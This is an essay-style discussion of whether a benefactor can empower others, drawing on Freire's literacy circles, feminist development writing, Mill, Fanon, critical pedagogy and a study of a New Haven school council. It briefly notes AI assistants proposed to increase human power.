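# Whether an outside agent can empower someone

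## What it means to empower someone, and why it can seem impossible

To empower someone is to give them power, or to help them get it. Social workers, teachers, charities and development agencies have described their work this way since the late 1970s, and for about as long other people have doubted that anyone can empower someone else. Suppose a city housing official creates a seat for tenants on the housing board because he thinks they should have a say in how the city runs their buildings. The tenants elect a neighbour, who reads the budget and votes, and her vote sometimes decides whether the city repairs the lifts in a tower block. No tenant could do any of this a year earlier, but the official can abolish the seat at any time with a memo.

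Someone who gives tenants a seat on the board and a vote on the budget can seem to have empowered them, since they now have a say in how the money is spent. He can also seem to have only lent them a little of his own power, which they keep as long as he allows it. People who take the second view often add that tenants who had forced their way onto the board would have a different kind of power, even with the same seat and vote.

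The official is a *benefactor*, the outside party, human or machine, who sets out to empower someone. The seat is *conferred power*, which a person has because someone else gave it or keeps supplying it. It is also *revocable power*, because the benefactor can withdraw it at will, even if he never would. Conferred power need not be revocable. If the city wrote the seat into a charter that the official had no authority to amend, the tenants would still have the seat because someone gave it to them, but he could not take it back.

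### Two senses of "empower"

Part of the trouble comes from the history of the word. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of *empower* to 1648, in the sense of giving someone official authority or legal power, and its example is a woman who empowered her attorney to act on her behalf. Empowering someone in this sense is not paradoxical, because one party already has the authority and gives it to another. The attorney is empowered once the client signs. She can usually cancel the arrangement later, but the attorney's authority is still considered real until then.

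Social movements later used the word for something people do themselves. *Taking the Power out of Empowerment*, an account of the idea in India, traces its adoption by radical movements, especially women's movements, from the 1970s onwards. According to Calvès (2009), in *« Empowerment »*, they meant a bottom-up process of consciousness-raising (people comparing their experiences and working out the common causes) and political mobilisation against unequal power structures. This is *self-generated empowerment*, power that people gain through their own reflection, organisation and action. The verb still takes an object, though, so "the agency empowered the women" is grammatical, but it sounds like a mistake to anyone who has the movements' sense in mind.

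The idea of taking power was part of the word "empower" long before the 1970s. *Empowering Leadership* (Bolin, 1989), an article on how much say schoolteachers should have in their schools, mentions an obsolete meaning: to gain power, or to assume power over something. The top-down sense, in which someone in authority grants power to others, also survived. The historian Joanne Meyerowitz describes its return in American companies in *How 'Women's Empowerment' Lost Its Meaning* (2024). By the late 1990s, companies including Polaroid, Boeing, Visa and United Airlines had adopted the movements' word. Their "employee empowerment" usually meant teamwork and a modest, revocable share in decisions while management kept control.

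Both senses leave open what the person gains the power to do. Julian Rappaport, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, noticed this gap in dictionary definitions and concluded in *Terms of Empowerment/Exemplars of Prevention* (1987) that empowerment always concerns authority over some specific thing, not over everything, and that nobody can understand it by looking at a person in isolation. The question "Are the tenants empowered?" is therefore incomplete, because they may have real power over lift repairs and none over rents.

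### What a benefactor might hand over

A benefactor might try to confer resources and options, or formal authority, or the capacity and the will to act. These behave very differently.

Resources and options include money, information, legal advice and a wider choice of schools or jobs. The official, for example, can send the tenants the board papers a week early and pay for childcare on meeting nights. Formal authority is the right to vote, sign, veto or hire. One person can give another resources, options or formal authority. The transfer is complete when the payment clears or the bylaw takes effect, and the recipient need not have done anything or even wanted it.

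Capacity and will are harder to give someone than a seat. To use her seat well, the tenants' representative has to know how to read a budget and how to line up votes before the meeting starts. She also has to think it worth turning up and be willing to annoy the man who gave her the seat. He can pay for a course on municipal finance, but she has to learn the material. He can do even less to give her the will to act, because if she opposes him on his instructions, she is carrying out his will rather than her own.

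The same division appears in *A Working Definition of Empowerment*, a list of qualities agreed on after long discussion. The list begins with decision-making power, access to information and resources, and a range of options wider than yes or no, all of which a benefactor could supply quickly. It then adds assertiveness, a feeling that one can make a difference, learning to think critically, and learning about and expressing anger. An outsider can encourage these, but it is much less clear what giving them to someone would involve.

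Writers switch between two meanings of "empower" without noticing. Jay Drydyk, who works on the ethics of development, points out that the United Nations' *Human Development Report 2000* uses the word sometimes as a synonym for "enable" and sometimes for "enable and motivate". Money and legal rights can enable people, but motivating them also involves their will, and nearly all the disagreement about empowerment is about that.

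Some of the bitterness around the term "empowerment" comes from benefactors who provide something easier to give and call it empowerment. *Taking the Power out of Empowerment* criticises Indian policy for substituting microfinance and political quotas for empowerment. Microfinance provides a resource, very small loans, and quotas provide formal authority through reserved seats. Both may be well worth having, but the paper objects to treating them as the whole of empowerment. According to openDemocracy's *Putting power back into empowerment*, earlier women's programmes worked differently. They offered few hand-outs or services and mainly provided new ideas and information, which the women used to decide what they wanted to change and how. This suggests that outsiders can contribute ideas and information, but the women had to act on them themselves.

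Researchers probably can't find out whether people have the capacity and the will to act by asking whether they feel in control. A tenant, for example, may feel empowered by taking part in a board that ignores her. In *Can We Empower Others?*, Gruber and Trickett (1987) studied a public high school in New Haven whose teachers had set up a council to share control with parents and students. They distinguish between a sense of control over one's life, a wider set of choices, and the decision-making power people actually have in an organisation, and they chose to study the last. They saw no clear link between having structures for shared decisions and feeling empowered. Douglas Perkins, a community psychologist, complains in *Empowerment* (2010) that far too many studies have been about making people feel empowered, and too few about people gaining the power to improve their material conditions.

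### Three claims inside one paradox

When people say that nobody can empower anybody else, they may mean any of three things:

1. **The conceptual claim.** Claiming power is part of being empowered, so power that someone merely receives is not empowerment, whatever it allows them to do.
2. **The structural claim.** The giver keeps the position from which the power came, so the gift is partial at best, and often the giver can take it back.
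3. **The causal claim.** Help breeds dependence, so people end up less able to act for themselves.

The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire made the conceptual claim famous. O'Neil, Domingo and Valters give a blunt modern version in *Progress on women's empowerment*, from the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank. They hold that nobody can do empowerment to women or for them, because women are the agents of their own empowerment. No field trial could refute this, just as none could refute the view that one adult cannot apologise on another's behalf. But a hard case can challenge it. Suppose a prisoner is released because of campaigners he has never heard of. He obviously has more power over his life than he had the day before. Anyone who keeps the conceptual claim must deny that the campaigners empowered him, and then has to explain why empowerment matters so much if a person can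 gain that much power without it.

The claim is also narrower than it sounds. O'Neil and colleagues list constitutional and legal reform and changes in social and economic policy among the conditions that make women's empowerment possible, and legislators and officials must enact those. On this view, outsiders have plenty to do, but they can't call the result their own work.

The structural claim is about the benefactor's position. In its crude form, the claim is that the official can abolish the tenants' seat with a memo. In its subtler form, he keeps an advantage even if he never writes the memo, because he still has the staff, the files and the first draft of the agenda. Gruber and Trickett have this second form in mind when they conclude that a grant of power stays partial unless the group that already holds power changes the circumstances that gave it that power. Writing the tenants'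 seat into the charter would protect it from the official's memo but leave his other advantages in place.

A benefactor may keep control without acting in bad faith. Bolin observes that a school administrator is unlikely to hand responsibility to teachers whose ability or commitment she doubts when she must answer for the results. The housing official is in the same position, since the newspapers will ring him, not the tenants, when a lift fails. An investigator can look for evidence for or against the structural claim while the benefactor is still in place, by checking bylaws and minutes to see who can dissolve the board, who puts items on the agenda, and whose proposals pass.

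The objection holds even if power is not a fixed stock and the tenants' gain need not be the official's loss. Rappaport offers a similar idea as a hypothesis for testing. He suggests that empowerment does not get used up, and that an organisation that adopts it as an ideology tends to find its resources expanding. He may be right, but both sides can grow more powerful while one keeps the ability to take away the other's power.

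The causal claim is about *dependence*, the gap between what a person can do with the benefactor's help and what the same person can do without it. Suppose the tenants would win two repair disputes in ten on their own, and eight with a lawyer the official pays for. The gap is six because the lawyer is good, and the tenants are no worse at arguing than they were. Now suppose that after five years of leaving everything to the lawyer, they could win only one in ten by themselves. The gap is then seven, and part of it is damage to the tenants' own ability. People who say that help breeds dependence usually mean this damage, but a large gap alone does not establish it. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to see what people can do once the help has stopped and compare them with similar people who never had it.

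The damage could plausibly happen in more than one way. Gruber and Trickett warn that temporary, deliberate nurturing may turn into permanent dominance, either because leaders won't let go or because followers get used to following. They present this as a risk they did not measure, and they add that going without such guidance may do even more harm. Rappaport blames the vocabulary of the helping professions. When people get better without a professional, professionals call it "spontaneous remission" or a "placebo effect", as if the improvement were an error in the data. People who hear themselves described this way learn to think of help as scarce and of themselves as weak.

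A reader can easily accept one of these claims and deny the others. Tenants who marched on city hall to get their seat meet the standard set by the conceptual claim, even though the official can still abolish the seat. Tenants who never asked for a seat, and keep it only as long as the official allows, may still become far better at organising over three years of meetings, in which case the causal claim is false of them. The problems also need different remedies. A charter could stop the official from abolishing the seat by memo, which training cannot do, but tenants who cannot read a budget would still need the training.

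### How the question reached the professions

Both the left and the right used the term "empowerment" from early on. Perkins traces its current use to Barbara Solomon's 1976 book on social work in oppressed Black communities. He recounts that a year later Peter Berger and Richard Neuhaus used the word in a monograph for a conservative think tank, arguing that churches, neighbourhood groups and other voluntary bodies should take over much of what government programmes did.

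Rappaport turned empowerment into a programme for professionals. His field, community psychology, studies people in their neighbourhoods and organisations as well as individually. In 1981 he argued that empowerment should guide social policy. He thought programmes that experts design and manage tend to treat people in distress as passive and childlike, defined by their needs and unable to act in their own interest. In Perkins's summary, policy-makers and professionals should move away from this paternalism, and even from advocating on other people's behalf. People may sometimes need assistance, information or expert advice, but they should be as active as possible in designing and controlling the help they get. Rappaport argued for this on grounds of both justice and practicality.

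Rappaport had set empowerment against prevention, the effort to stop mental illness and other problems before they start. In 1987 he partly retracted this, writing that he had been mistaken to suggest that the two were necessarily incompatible. He now described prevention as one strategy among several, and empowerment as what the field existed to understand and bring about. He defined empowerment as the process by which people, organisations and communities gain mastery over their affairs.

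That definition puts the professional in the same position as the housing official. A nurse can prevent measles in a child who has no idea what the needle is for, but people can't gain mastery over their own affairs without knowingly taking part. A psychologist who makes other people's mastery her goal also still has the salary, the expertise and, usually, the final say over the programme. Rappaport's wording shows how unsettled the matter was, since he wanted interventions to "stimulate, facilitate, or create" empowerment. Someone who accepts the conceptual claim can agree that an outsider may stimulate or facilitate empowerment, but denies that an outsider can create it.

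The question also arises for AI. Some researchers propose building an *assistant*, an AI system that acts alongside a person to serve them, with the explicit objective of increasing human power. One proposed measure of that power, channel-capacity empowerment, is expressed in bits. Such an assistant would be a benefactor in the full sense, and the power it gave might last only as long as it kept cooperating.

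## The view that people must win power for themselves

The conceptual claim that power someone merely receives is not empowerment has roots in adult literacy classes. In the early 1960s Paulo Freire ran literacy programmes in the north-east of Brazil. Brazilian law then denied the vote to anyone who could not read, so every class that finished the course could add names to the electoral roll. After the army seized power in 1964, Freire went to prison and then into a long exile. *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (Freire, 1970) explains the thinking behind his method and illustrates it with remarks from peasants he had interviewed.

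### Freire's argument

Freire defines oppression as exploiting another person or hindering his efforts to act as a responsible person. A landowner who feeds his workers well and settles their quarrels fairly still oppresses them in the second way if he makes all their decisions.

*False generosity* is Freire's term for giving that leaves in place the injustice that makes the giving necessary. A landowner who underpays his workers and hands out food at Christmas can go on being generous only if they stay poor. According to Freire, this is why such givers become desperate at the slightest threat to the source of their generosity. Real generosity means fighting the causes of the need so that fewer people have to ask for help, which suggests that benefactors can be roughly tested by whether they would be pleased if nobody needed them.

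This argument works well against the landowner but less well against a stranger who sends money to people he has never wronged, since the stranger gains nothing from their poverty. Freire makes a different complaint about well-meaning outsiders, using schooling as his example. In what he calls the *banking* model of education, the teacher makes deposits, which the students receive, memorise and repeat. They learn that Belém is the capital of Pará without asking what Belém means for Pará, or Pará for Brazil. Freire lists ten habits of such teaching. Most are familiar, such as the teacher talking while the students meekly listen. In an odder one, the teacher acts and the students have the illusion of acting through him.

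Freire argues that the more diligently students store the deposits, the less they develop *critical consciousness* (*conscientização*), the ability to see the causes of their oppression and act against them. Changing the content of the lessons does not help, in his view, because a revolutionary who drills slogans into peasants is also making deposits. He criticizes such revolutionaries as harshly as he criticizes schoolmasters.

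On this account, people who have spent their lives obeying a boss lack power and have also learned to see the world, and themselves, as he does. They hear so often that they are lazy and ignorant that they come to believe it, and the better life they imagine is the boss's life. Freire says that a peasant promoted to overseer nearly always treats his old comrades more harshly than the owner did. He calls the underlying condition the *fear of freedom*. To be free, people would have to reject the boss's instructions and rely on their own judgement, and they are afraid of that responsibility.

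Freire repeats a story he heard from a sociologist friend about armed peasants in Latin America who took over a large estate. They planned to hold the landowner hostage, but none of them had the courage to guard him. A benefactor can provide weapons and land, but the peasants had both and were still afraid. Freire interprets this to mean that the boss was "inside" them. They may also have had a reasonable fear of what the army would do to the guard when it arrived, and his account gives no way to tell the two explanations apart.

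Freire concludes that freedom "is acquired by conquest, not by gift." In his view, oppressed people are objects of other people's decisions, and liberation means becoming subjects, who reflect and act for themselves. Someone who frees them without their own reflection has made one more decision about them, which Freire compares to saving objects from a burning building. They now take instructions from someone kinder, but because they are still used to taking instructions, the next leader can manipulate them as easily as the last.

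This argument combines a moral complaint with a prediction. The complaint is that treating people as objects wrongs them even if everything turns out well. The prediction is that people whom others free in this way will fall under a new master or become masters themselves. Only the prediction can be tested, and Freire supports it with anecdotes and interviews. He does not compare villages where outsiders handed over the land with villages where peasants organised first.

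### How a literacy circle worked

Freire's method shows what he thought an outsider could properly do. Before any lessons, a team spent time in the district, listening to residents and noting the words they used and the subjects they kept coming back to. Freire called these subjects *generative themes*, because discussing one tends to open up others. The team then chose a set of words, usually fewer than twenty, that mattered to residents and together covered the sounds of Portuguese. An artist or photographer made a picture of a familiar scene for each word.

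In the evenings the group sat in a circle and looked at the pictures on slides, and a coordinator (Freire avoided the word "teacher") asked what they saw. The first pictures had no text. They showed scenes such as a man beside a well, and the group discussed which parts nature had provided and which parts people had made, such as the well, which someone like them had dug. Freire wanted labourers who thought they knew nothing to notice that they already changed the world through their work, and to see reading as one more thing they could do in it.

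The group discussed a scene before studying a word related to it. For *tijolo* ("brick"), the scene was building work. The coordinator then broke the word into *ti-jo-lo* and showed each syllable's family: *ta, te, ti, to, tu*, then *ja, je, ji, jo, ju*, then *la, le, li, lo, lu*. The participants combined these syllables into words that nobody had shown them, such as *loja* (shop), *lote* (plot of land) and *luta* (struggle). Because the learners found the words themselves, this was about as far from the banking model as an alphabet lesson can get, even though the coordinator supplied the syllables. At Angicos, a small town in Rio Grande do Norte, the organisers reported in 1963 that they had taught about 300 people to read in roughly forty hours of classes.

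Participants did not always want to be asked questions. One peasant in a circle suggested that the coordinator explain the pictures first, since that would take less time and wouldn't give them a headache. Freire also describes groups that interrupted a lively discussion to apologise, saying they ought to keep quiet and let the educator talk because he was the one who knew things. He treats both as symptoms of the self-contempt that the method was supposed to cure, though the peasant's suggestion sounds at least as much like tiredness after a day's work.

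A successful discussion could overturn the educator's plans. In a Santiago tenement, an educator who wanted to discuss alcoholism showed residents a picture of a drunk man walking down the street while three young men talked on a corner. The residents said the drunk was the only useful man in the picture, because he was on his way home from a day of badly paid work and worrying about his family. A questionnaire or lecture about drinking would probably not have revealed this view.

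An outsider still had a good deal of control in Freire's programmes, the classic case of people learning to free themselves. He chose which themes became pictures and the order in which they came up, and he knew roughly where he hoped the conversation would go. The programmes also needed money for slides and projectors. According to *Sublation Magazine*, a left-wing opinion magazine, part of their funding came from the US government through the Alliance for Progress, the aid scheme that the Kennedy administration set up after the Cuban Revolution had alarmed it.

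### Neither a gift nor a solo achievement

Freire did not believe that the oppressed must liberate themselves without outsiders, though people often cite him for that view. The contents page of his book describes liberation as "not a gift, not a self-achievement, but a mutual process", and he writes in the first chapter that nobody frees himself by his own efforts alone or is freed by others. Later in the book he makes the same point about speech: no one can say a true word alone or say it on another person's behalf.

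Freire rejects the idea that people can liberate themselves alone as firmly as the idea that a donor can liberate them. A government that wants to spend less on people might use the slogan "people must empower themselves", but Freire doesn't support this use. He writes that members of the oppressing class who change sides have played a fundamental role throughout the history of liberation struggles, and that the struggle must include having more to eat, though it can't stop there.

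Freire asks these converts to trust the people. He says they tend to bring their old prejudices with them, especially a lack of confidence in the people's ability to think, and so they believe they must carry out the transformation themselves. He prefers an ally who trusts the people and joins their fight to one who does a thousand things in their favour without trusting them. By this standard, the housing official may come to the tenants' meetings, bring the figures, and tell them he thinks their plan is a mistake, but he may not write their demands for them or keep the meeting going until they agree with him.

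Freire's position is therefore weaker and more plausible than the conceptual claim as people usually state it. An outsider can be one cause of someone's empowerment, even a necessary one, but not the only cause, because the person's own reflection and action are part of what "empowerment" means.

### "Power from within"

Feminists working in development drew on Freire from the 1970s on, and some of them stated the point more strongly than he had. In *Women's empowerment*, Cornwall (2014) reviewed their writings from the 1980s and 1990s and found that many of these feminists insisted that nobody could give empowerment to anyone else.

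Jo Rowlands gave the fullest version in *Questioning Empowerment* (1997), which draws on her work with women's groups in Honduras. She distinguishes four meanings of "power". *Power over* is control of other people. *Power to* is the ability to get something done, and *power with* is what people can do as a group that they could not do alone. *Power from within* is the self-respect that lets a person see herself as someone who may act. Rowlands regards the last as essential because women who have lived under oppression often come to accept its limits as their own. Empowerment must therefore include the processes by which they come to see themselves as able and entitled to take part in decisions. An agency can reserve seats for women on a village council, but the women themselves must come to see that they are able and entitled to use them. Cornwall concludes from Rowlands's work that empowerment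 is not something one person can do to or for another.

That inference is too hasty. A doctor cannot sleep for an insomniac, but she can put him to sleep. Similarly, nobody can feel entitled on a woman's behalf, but a good teacher or a change in the law might bring her to feel entitled. Rowlands has shown that the woman herself must have this feeling, but she would need a further argument to show that outsiders can't produce it. Feminist practice at the time suggests that few people believed they couldn't. Cornwall records that the same movement invested heavily in skilled facilitation, since it could stimulate critical consciousness and mobilise women in ways that simply putting them in a room together might not. Even Srilatha Batliwala, one of the sharpest defenders of the word's radical meaning, gave outside organisers a large role.

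In *Assessing women's empowerment*, Sarah Mosedale (2005) argues that wanting someone to be empowered implies that she is currently disempowered, meaning that existing power relations disadvantage her in her choices, opportunities and well-being. Mosedale holds that no third party can bestow empowerment, because the people concerned have to claim it. Like O'Neil and colleagues, she sees the role of agencies as creating favourable conditions.

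Mosedale's starting point makes her conclusion harder to defend. If a woman is disempowered because a bank will not lend to her without her husband's signature, then whoever repeals that rule directly removes some of her disempowerment without her having to do anything. She still has to go to the bank herself. Mosedale could reply that repealing the rule only created a favourable condition, but then "favourable conditions" would include the removal of nearly every obstacle the woman faced.

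In 1997 the economist Gita Sen gave a practical reason for drawing the line so firmly. She warned that once governments and agencies think of themselves as "empowering" people through programmes, they can easily come to treat empowerment as another handout and neglect the slower work of building people's confidence. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it concerns how agencies behave when they are allowed to call a loan "empowerment", not whether an outsider could ever empower somebody.

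### Mill and Fanon on freedom that others grant

John Stuart Mill had made a similar argument about whole nations more than a century before. In "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" (1859), he argued that a free country should generally not help another people overthrow its own government. He held that a people is ready for free institutions only if enough of its members will brave labour and danger to get them. If they do not love liberty enough to win it from native rulers, liberty given to them by foreigners will not last, because sooner or later they will let someone at home take it away.

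Mill relies on struggle in two ways that are easy to confuse. He treats it as evidence, because a people that wins its own revolution has shown the determination to defend the result. He also treats it as training, because he thought people best acquire the virtues of free citizens during a hard fight to become free. If struggle is only evidence, help does no damage to people who were already determined, and the benefactor's difficulty is telling who they are. If struggle is also training, help that shortens the fight can leave even determined people less able to keep what they win. This second possibility is a version of the causal claim about dependence, applied to a country.

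Unlike the conceptual claim, this is a prediction, and researchers have since tested it against the record of governments that foreign powers installed. It also rests on Mill's weak assumption that a people who really wanted freedom could usually beat a ruler who had only native force behind him. A government with machine guns and a secret police can hold down a population that badly wants to be rid of it, so a failed revolt is weak evidence that people don't want freedom. Mill partly saw the problem and made an exception where a foreign army props up the tyrant. Outside help then restores a balance that the foreign army has upset. He thought that Britain could honourably have acted to stop Russia from helping Austria crush the Hungarian revolution in 1849.

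Mill, who had spent his career in the East India Company, made another exception that has aged much worse. He denied that the rule against intervention protected peoples he called barbarous, and he thought foreign conquest might benefit them. The duty to win one's own freedom thus applied only to nations he considered civilised. This exception seems to reflect the lack of confidence in other people's ability to think that Freire described.

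In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, considers the end of slavery in the French colonies through Hegel's story of master and slave, in which each side wins recognition from the other by risking his life. Fanon thought that the French slave never had this fight, and that one day the master simply recognised him. In his view, the freed man's way of life changed, but he did not become a different person, and when he later fought for liberty and justice, they were the white man's liberty and justice. In *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961), written during the Algerian war, Fanon later argued that violent struggle frees colonised people from their feeling of inferiority. Freire quotes that book on colonised men who turn their aggression on each other.

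Fanon's account simplifies the history. Paris had already decided to free the enslaved people of Martinique, but their revolt on 22 May 1848 forced the governor to proclaim emancipation the next day, before the decree reached the island. It is hard to say whether that freedom was granted or won, and many reforms that officials present as gifts were prompted in part by an uprising or a strike.

Fighting may well have cured some people of feeling inferior, but Fanon's clinical evidence shows that it harmed others. The last part of *The Wretched of the Earth* consists of psychiatric cases from the war, and some of the patients were fighters. One man who had planted a bomb that killed ten people suffered anxiety and thoughts of suicide every year around the same date, long after his country had become independent.

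### If claiming power is part of the definition

The conceptual claim depends on defining empowerment as power that a person has claimed for herself, so it fits any result. Under this definition, if a women's group thrives for thirty years after an agency founded it, the women must have claimed their power at some point, and if the group collapses, they never did.

Other people define empowerment differently. Uphoff (2012), a political scientist at Cornell University who wrote about empowerment for development agencies, reports that it is commonly understood as having power, being able to exercise it, and benefiting from it. On that definition, the tenant who votes on the budget is empowered however she got her seat. She and her critics might agree on every fact about the housing board and still disagree about whether she is empowered. Since more facts would not settle the disagreement, they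 can only ask which definition describes something worth caring about.

Defenders of the stricter definition have a reasonable concern, since people who claimed their power have usually learned how to organise and know they can do it again. But "claiming" can refer to how people got the power or to what they do with it afterwards. If it refers to how they got it, the definition gives absurd results. Nearly every woman who votes today inherited the right from earlier generations who campaigned for it, and the definition implies that having the vote does not empower her because she did not fight for it herself.

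If claiming power refers to what people do with it, the definition is far more sensible, and gifts of power become much less suspect. The tenants' representative claims a seat she never asked for the first time she votes against the official who created it. The conceptual claim then implies that the official's gift is incomplete until she does something with it, but gives him no reason to withhold the seat.

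Gifts that people never claim in this sense can still do them a great deal of good. Even if Fanon was right about the psychology of emancipation, a woman freed in 1848 could leave the plantation, and nobody could sell her children. Freire's comparison with a burning building also fits his argument poorly, because people in burning buildings generally want someone to carry them out, and few object afterwards that they weren't consulted. The comparison is fair to use against a benefactor who treats a lasting condition as an emergency and so never asks anyone's opinion, but it gives no reason to delay a rescue until the people inside have discussed it.

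### Who begins?

Freire acknowledges a problem with his own account. If the oppressed have absorbed their oppressor's view of the world, how can they help design the education meant to free them from it? They would presumably design it to turn themselves into bosses. There is also a political problem, since running a liberating education system takes power, and the oppressed by definition have none.

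Freire replies to the political version that only a government can change a whole school system, but organisers can run smaller educational projects with people now, in the course of organising them. His answer to the psychological version is less direct. He says people can contribute to their own liberation once they discover that they are "hosts" of the oppressor. A peasant told him that a man begins to find the courage to overcome his dependence when he realises that he is dependent. Freire holds that people make this discovery through dialogue and action together, which still leaves open who starts the dialogue.

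Freire suggests in his chapter on the banking concept of education that students may not need an outsider to start their liberation. Even the most docile student lives in a world that contradicts what his teachers tell him, and sooner or later he may notice. But Freire adds that the revolutionary educator cannot wait for this to happen. This concedes a lot, because although liberation might start by itself, in practice someone who has already reached certain conclusions starts it before the student notices the contradiction.

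Freire's own examples suggest another way the process can begin. At a meeting of an *asentamiento*, one of the farm units created by the Chilean land reform, he heard a peasant leader say that people used to call them lazy drunkards, and that this was all lies: "We were exploited!" Freire uses the speech to show how quickly self-contempt fades once the situation starts to change. The change came through a government programme, though peasants had campaigned for it too. The respect and the land seem to have come first and the new consciousness afterwards. If no benefactor could start the process, one would expect roughly the reverse. One speech at one meeting proves little, but it is Freire's own evidence, and it counts against the stricter versions of his view.

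A further worry is who decides when people have reflected enough. Freire says that many peasants want land reform in order to become landowners and give orders to other workers, and he counts this as a sign that the boss is still inside them. He also says that true reflection leads to action. Suppose a group talks for a year and concludes that its members want to own their farms and be left alone. An educator who follows Freire closely can always say that they haven't truly reflected yet, and the method gives the group no equivalent way to find that the educator's conclusions are false.

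### The teacher who liberates

By the 1980s Freire's ideas had become a movement in American universities called *critical pedagogy*, and teachers who sympathised with it began to report problems. In *Why Doesn't This Feel Empowering?* (1989), Elizabeth Ellsworth described what happened when she tried it in a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The course followed an outcry over a racist effigy that a fraternity had put up for a themed party, and its students were to study racism on the campus and act against it.

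Ellsworth and her students followed the literature's advice on empowerment, student voice and dialogue. She writes that the results aggravated the racism, sexism and class prejudice that the class was trying to fight, and even reproduced banking education. She blames critical pedagogy's rationalist assumptions that everyone in the room can speak freely and that the better argument will then win. Her students were not equally safe in speaking. A Black student who described racism to a mostly white class took a risk that her listeners did not, and their polite questions could feel like a demand that she prove it. Ellsworth, who is white, also doubted that she could guide students towards understanding a racism that she had herself absorbed. She concluded that talk of empowerment and dialogue gives an illusion of equality while leaving the teacher's authority unchanged.

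This was a single class, reported on by its own teacher, but it does expose an assumption in Freire, who mostly writes as if the world divided into oppressors and oppressed. People in a literacy circle may all have the same boss and still be unequal. Freire quotes a peasant who says that peasants let off steam at home by shouting at their children and beating them. Freire presents this as an effect of the landowner's power, but the children might have explained it differently, and a circle in which their father speaks for "the people" may do little for them.

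A year later, in *Educational Foundations*, Jennifer Gore (1990), a teacher educator who worked within the same tradition, noted that the verb "empower" needs a subject, somebody who does the empowering. She found that in the writings of critical and feminist educators, the subject was nearly always the teacher. One of these educators credited the feminist teacher with the power to replace students' self-hatred with self-love. The theorists urged teachers to empower students but seldom considered what schools would let them do. They also divided the world into "us", who already have power, and "them", who need it, and criticized only the second group's condition.

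Gore takes most of her examples from Henry Giroux and Peter McLaren, two leading American theorists of the movement. She distinguishes their work from Freire's, which pays more attention to teaching in particular places. The criticism applies only partly to Freire. He had already rejected handing power to students, and he warned converts against thinking that they must be the ones to carry out the change. But someone still chooses the pictures, and he writes much more in his book about how leaders should treat the people than about how the people might dismiss their leaders.

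Gore thinks it is a mistake to say that a teacher has power and gives some of it away. She follows the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power exists only when people exercise it and that nobody can own it. A teacher who gives up her visible authority may end up steering the class in ways that are harder to see. Gore therefore defines empowerment more modestly, as exercising power in an attempt to help others exercise theirs, an attempt that may fail. Her own experience gave her reason to be cautious. She had encouraged her student teachers to question the school system and organise against it. Some decided they could not bear to teach in it and never entered the profession. Others looked for colleagues to organise with, found none, and went ahead alone, and their schools ostracised them for it.

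## The view that a giver keeps the power to take it back

Gore's student teachers had the will to act, but their schools ostracised them. People who badly want change can still fail to achieve it while someone else controls the institution they work in. The structural claim is that the same problem arises with benefactors, who usually keep the position that let them give power. After observing one school for four years, Gruber and Trickett believed that a gift of power there had failed for this reason. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) go further, arguing that a person who holds something only as long as someone else allows it is unfree, even if nobody ever takes it away.

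### A council of equals in New Haven

A group of teachers founded the High School in the Community, a public school in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1970. It had no principal, and the teachers ran it together, by consensus when they could. Some of them soon grew uneasy because neither parents nor students had a vote on school policy. They also had practical reasons to involve parents, since the school needed allies against attacks from outside and was applying for federal money whose guidelines favoured parent involvement.

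The teachers created a policy council, which first met in January 1971. Five parents, five students and five teachers sat on it, each with one vote. The first council wrote its own bylaws and gave itself authority over the general budget, hiring and firing, discipline, attendance, curriculum, admissions, the use of the building and anything else it thought appropriate.

Gruber and Trickett had unusually detailed records. One of them took verbatim notes of every council meeting until 1974. The records also include yearly interviews with every council member and all of the school's 20 to 23 teachers. A decade later, teachers told Trickett what had become of the council.

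At first it looked like a real governing body. In its first year it voted not to admit ninth-graders, against the wishes of most teachers. In a later year it insisted on interviewing job applicants itself and turned down every candidate for one post.

But by the spring of 1972 many members were telling interviewers that teachers kept important business away from the council and that most of what it discussed was trivial. The meeting notes support their complaint, since teachers had raised well over two-thirds of the issues. Teachers also made a habit of deciding things before the council could. They asked it to approve an attendance policy that was already in force, and in early 1973 they reorganised the school's administration without telling it. Over a third of the meetings in the last two years of the study failed to reach a quorum. In the final year, 1973–74, the council did not meet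 until February.

Nobody abolished the council or took away any votes. The housing official in the earlier example could end the tenants' seat with a memo, but these teachers did not need a formal order.

### How a partial gift shrinks

The council's members had equal votes, but the teachers knew more about the school. Teachers were in the building all day and heard the news from the school district, while parents knew mainly what their children told them. One parent complained that students and parents were "captives of the teacher group who bring up the agenda." The council had clear authority over the budget, but parents and students felt they knew too little to draft one, so they did little more than look over the teachers' version. When a teacher asked what the school should look for in a new English teacher, parents asked what the staff thought.

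Teachers also had to carry out most of what the council decided. One parent suggested dividing the year into three terms instead of four. A teacher replied that it would be "dangerous" for the council to consider this before the faculty had, since the faculty would have to make it work, and the council dropped the subject.

Gruber and Trickett infer a self-reinforcing process from this. The teachers give others a vote but keep the information, the expertise and the job of carrying out decisions, so the council decides little that matters. Once this becomes clear to everyone, council members stop coming and the teachers conclude that their evenings are better spent on their students. Nobody with power is then inclined to hand over more. By the spring of 1974, several teachers were saying that they didn't trust parents or wouldn't want parents running the school. Barely two years earlier, one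 of them had complained that the school hadn't yet managed to spread authority to the council.

An incident in 1973 supports the idea that information was a large part of the trouble. The school had lost several days to a teachers' strike, and the faculty brought the council a plan for rearranging the schedule. Normally the council would have approved it after a short discussion. This time the student members knew better than the teachers how other students were likely to react, and the council substantially rewrote the plan. The members had the same votes as before, and most of them were the same people. Gruber and Trickett suggest that the council would have done better to look for more questions of this kind, and that a rule requiring its agreement on some decisions would have made it harder to bypass.

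The council's independence over hiring fits less well. Teachers' expertise was greatest in judging job applicants, and parents often deferred to them for that reason, yet the council sometimes overruled them on hiring. Its willingness to overrule them in those years didn't come from an advantage in knowledge.

The study covered one school and had no other school to compare it with. Gruber and Trickett argue that the case generalises because sharing power should have been easy there. The school was small and new, its staff believed in equality, and the people with power had started the experiment themselves. If sharing power failed there, it should also fail in a large corporation. This is a fair way to argue from one case, but the council had other handicaps. It had no staff or budget, and it had no permanent chair because some members feared that one would have too much power. Members passed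 resolutions that nobody followed up. Many committees fail this way even when no one is trying to give power to anyone else, and the study can't separate the effect of bad organisation from the effect of the teachers' position.

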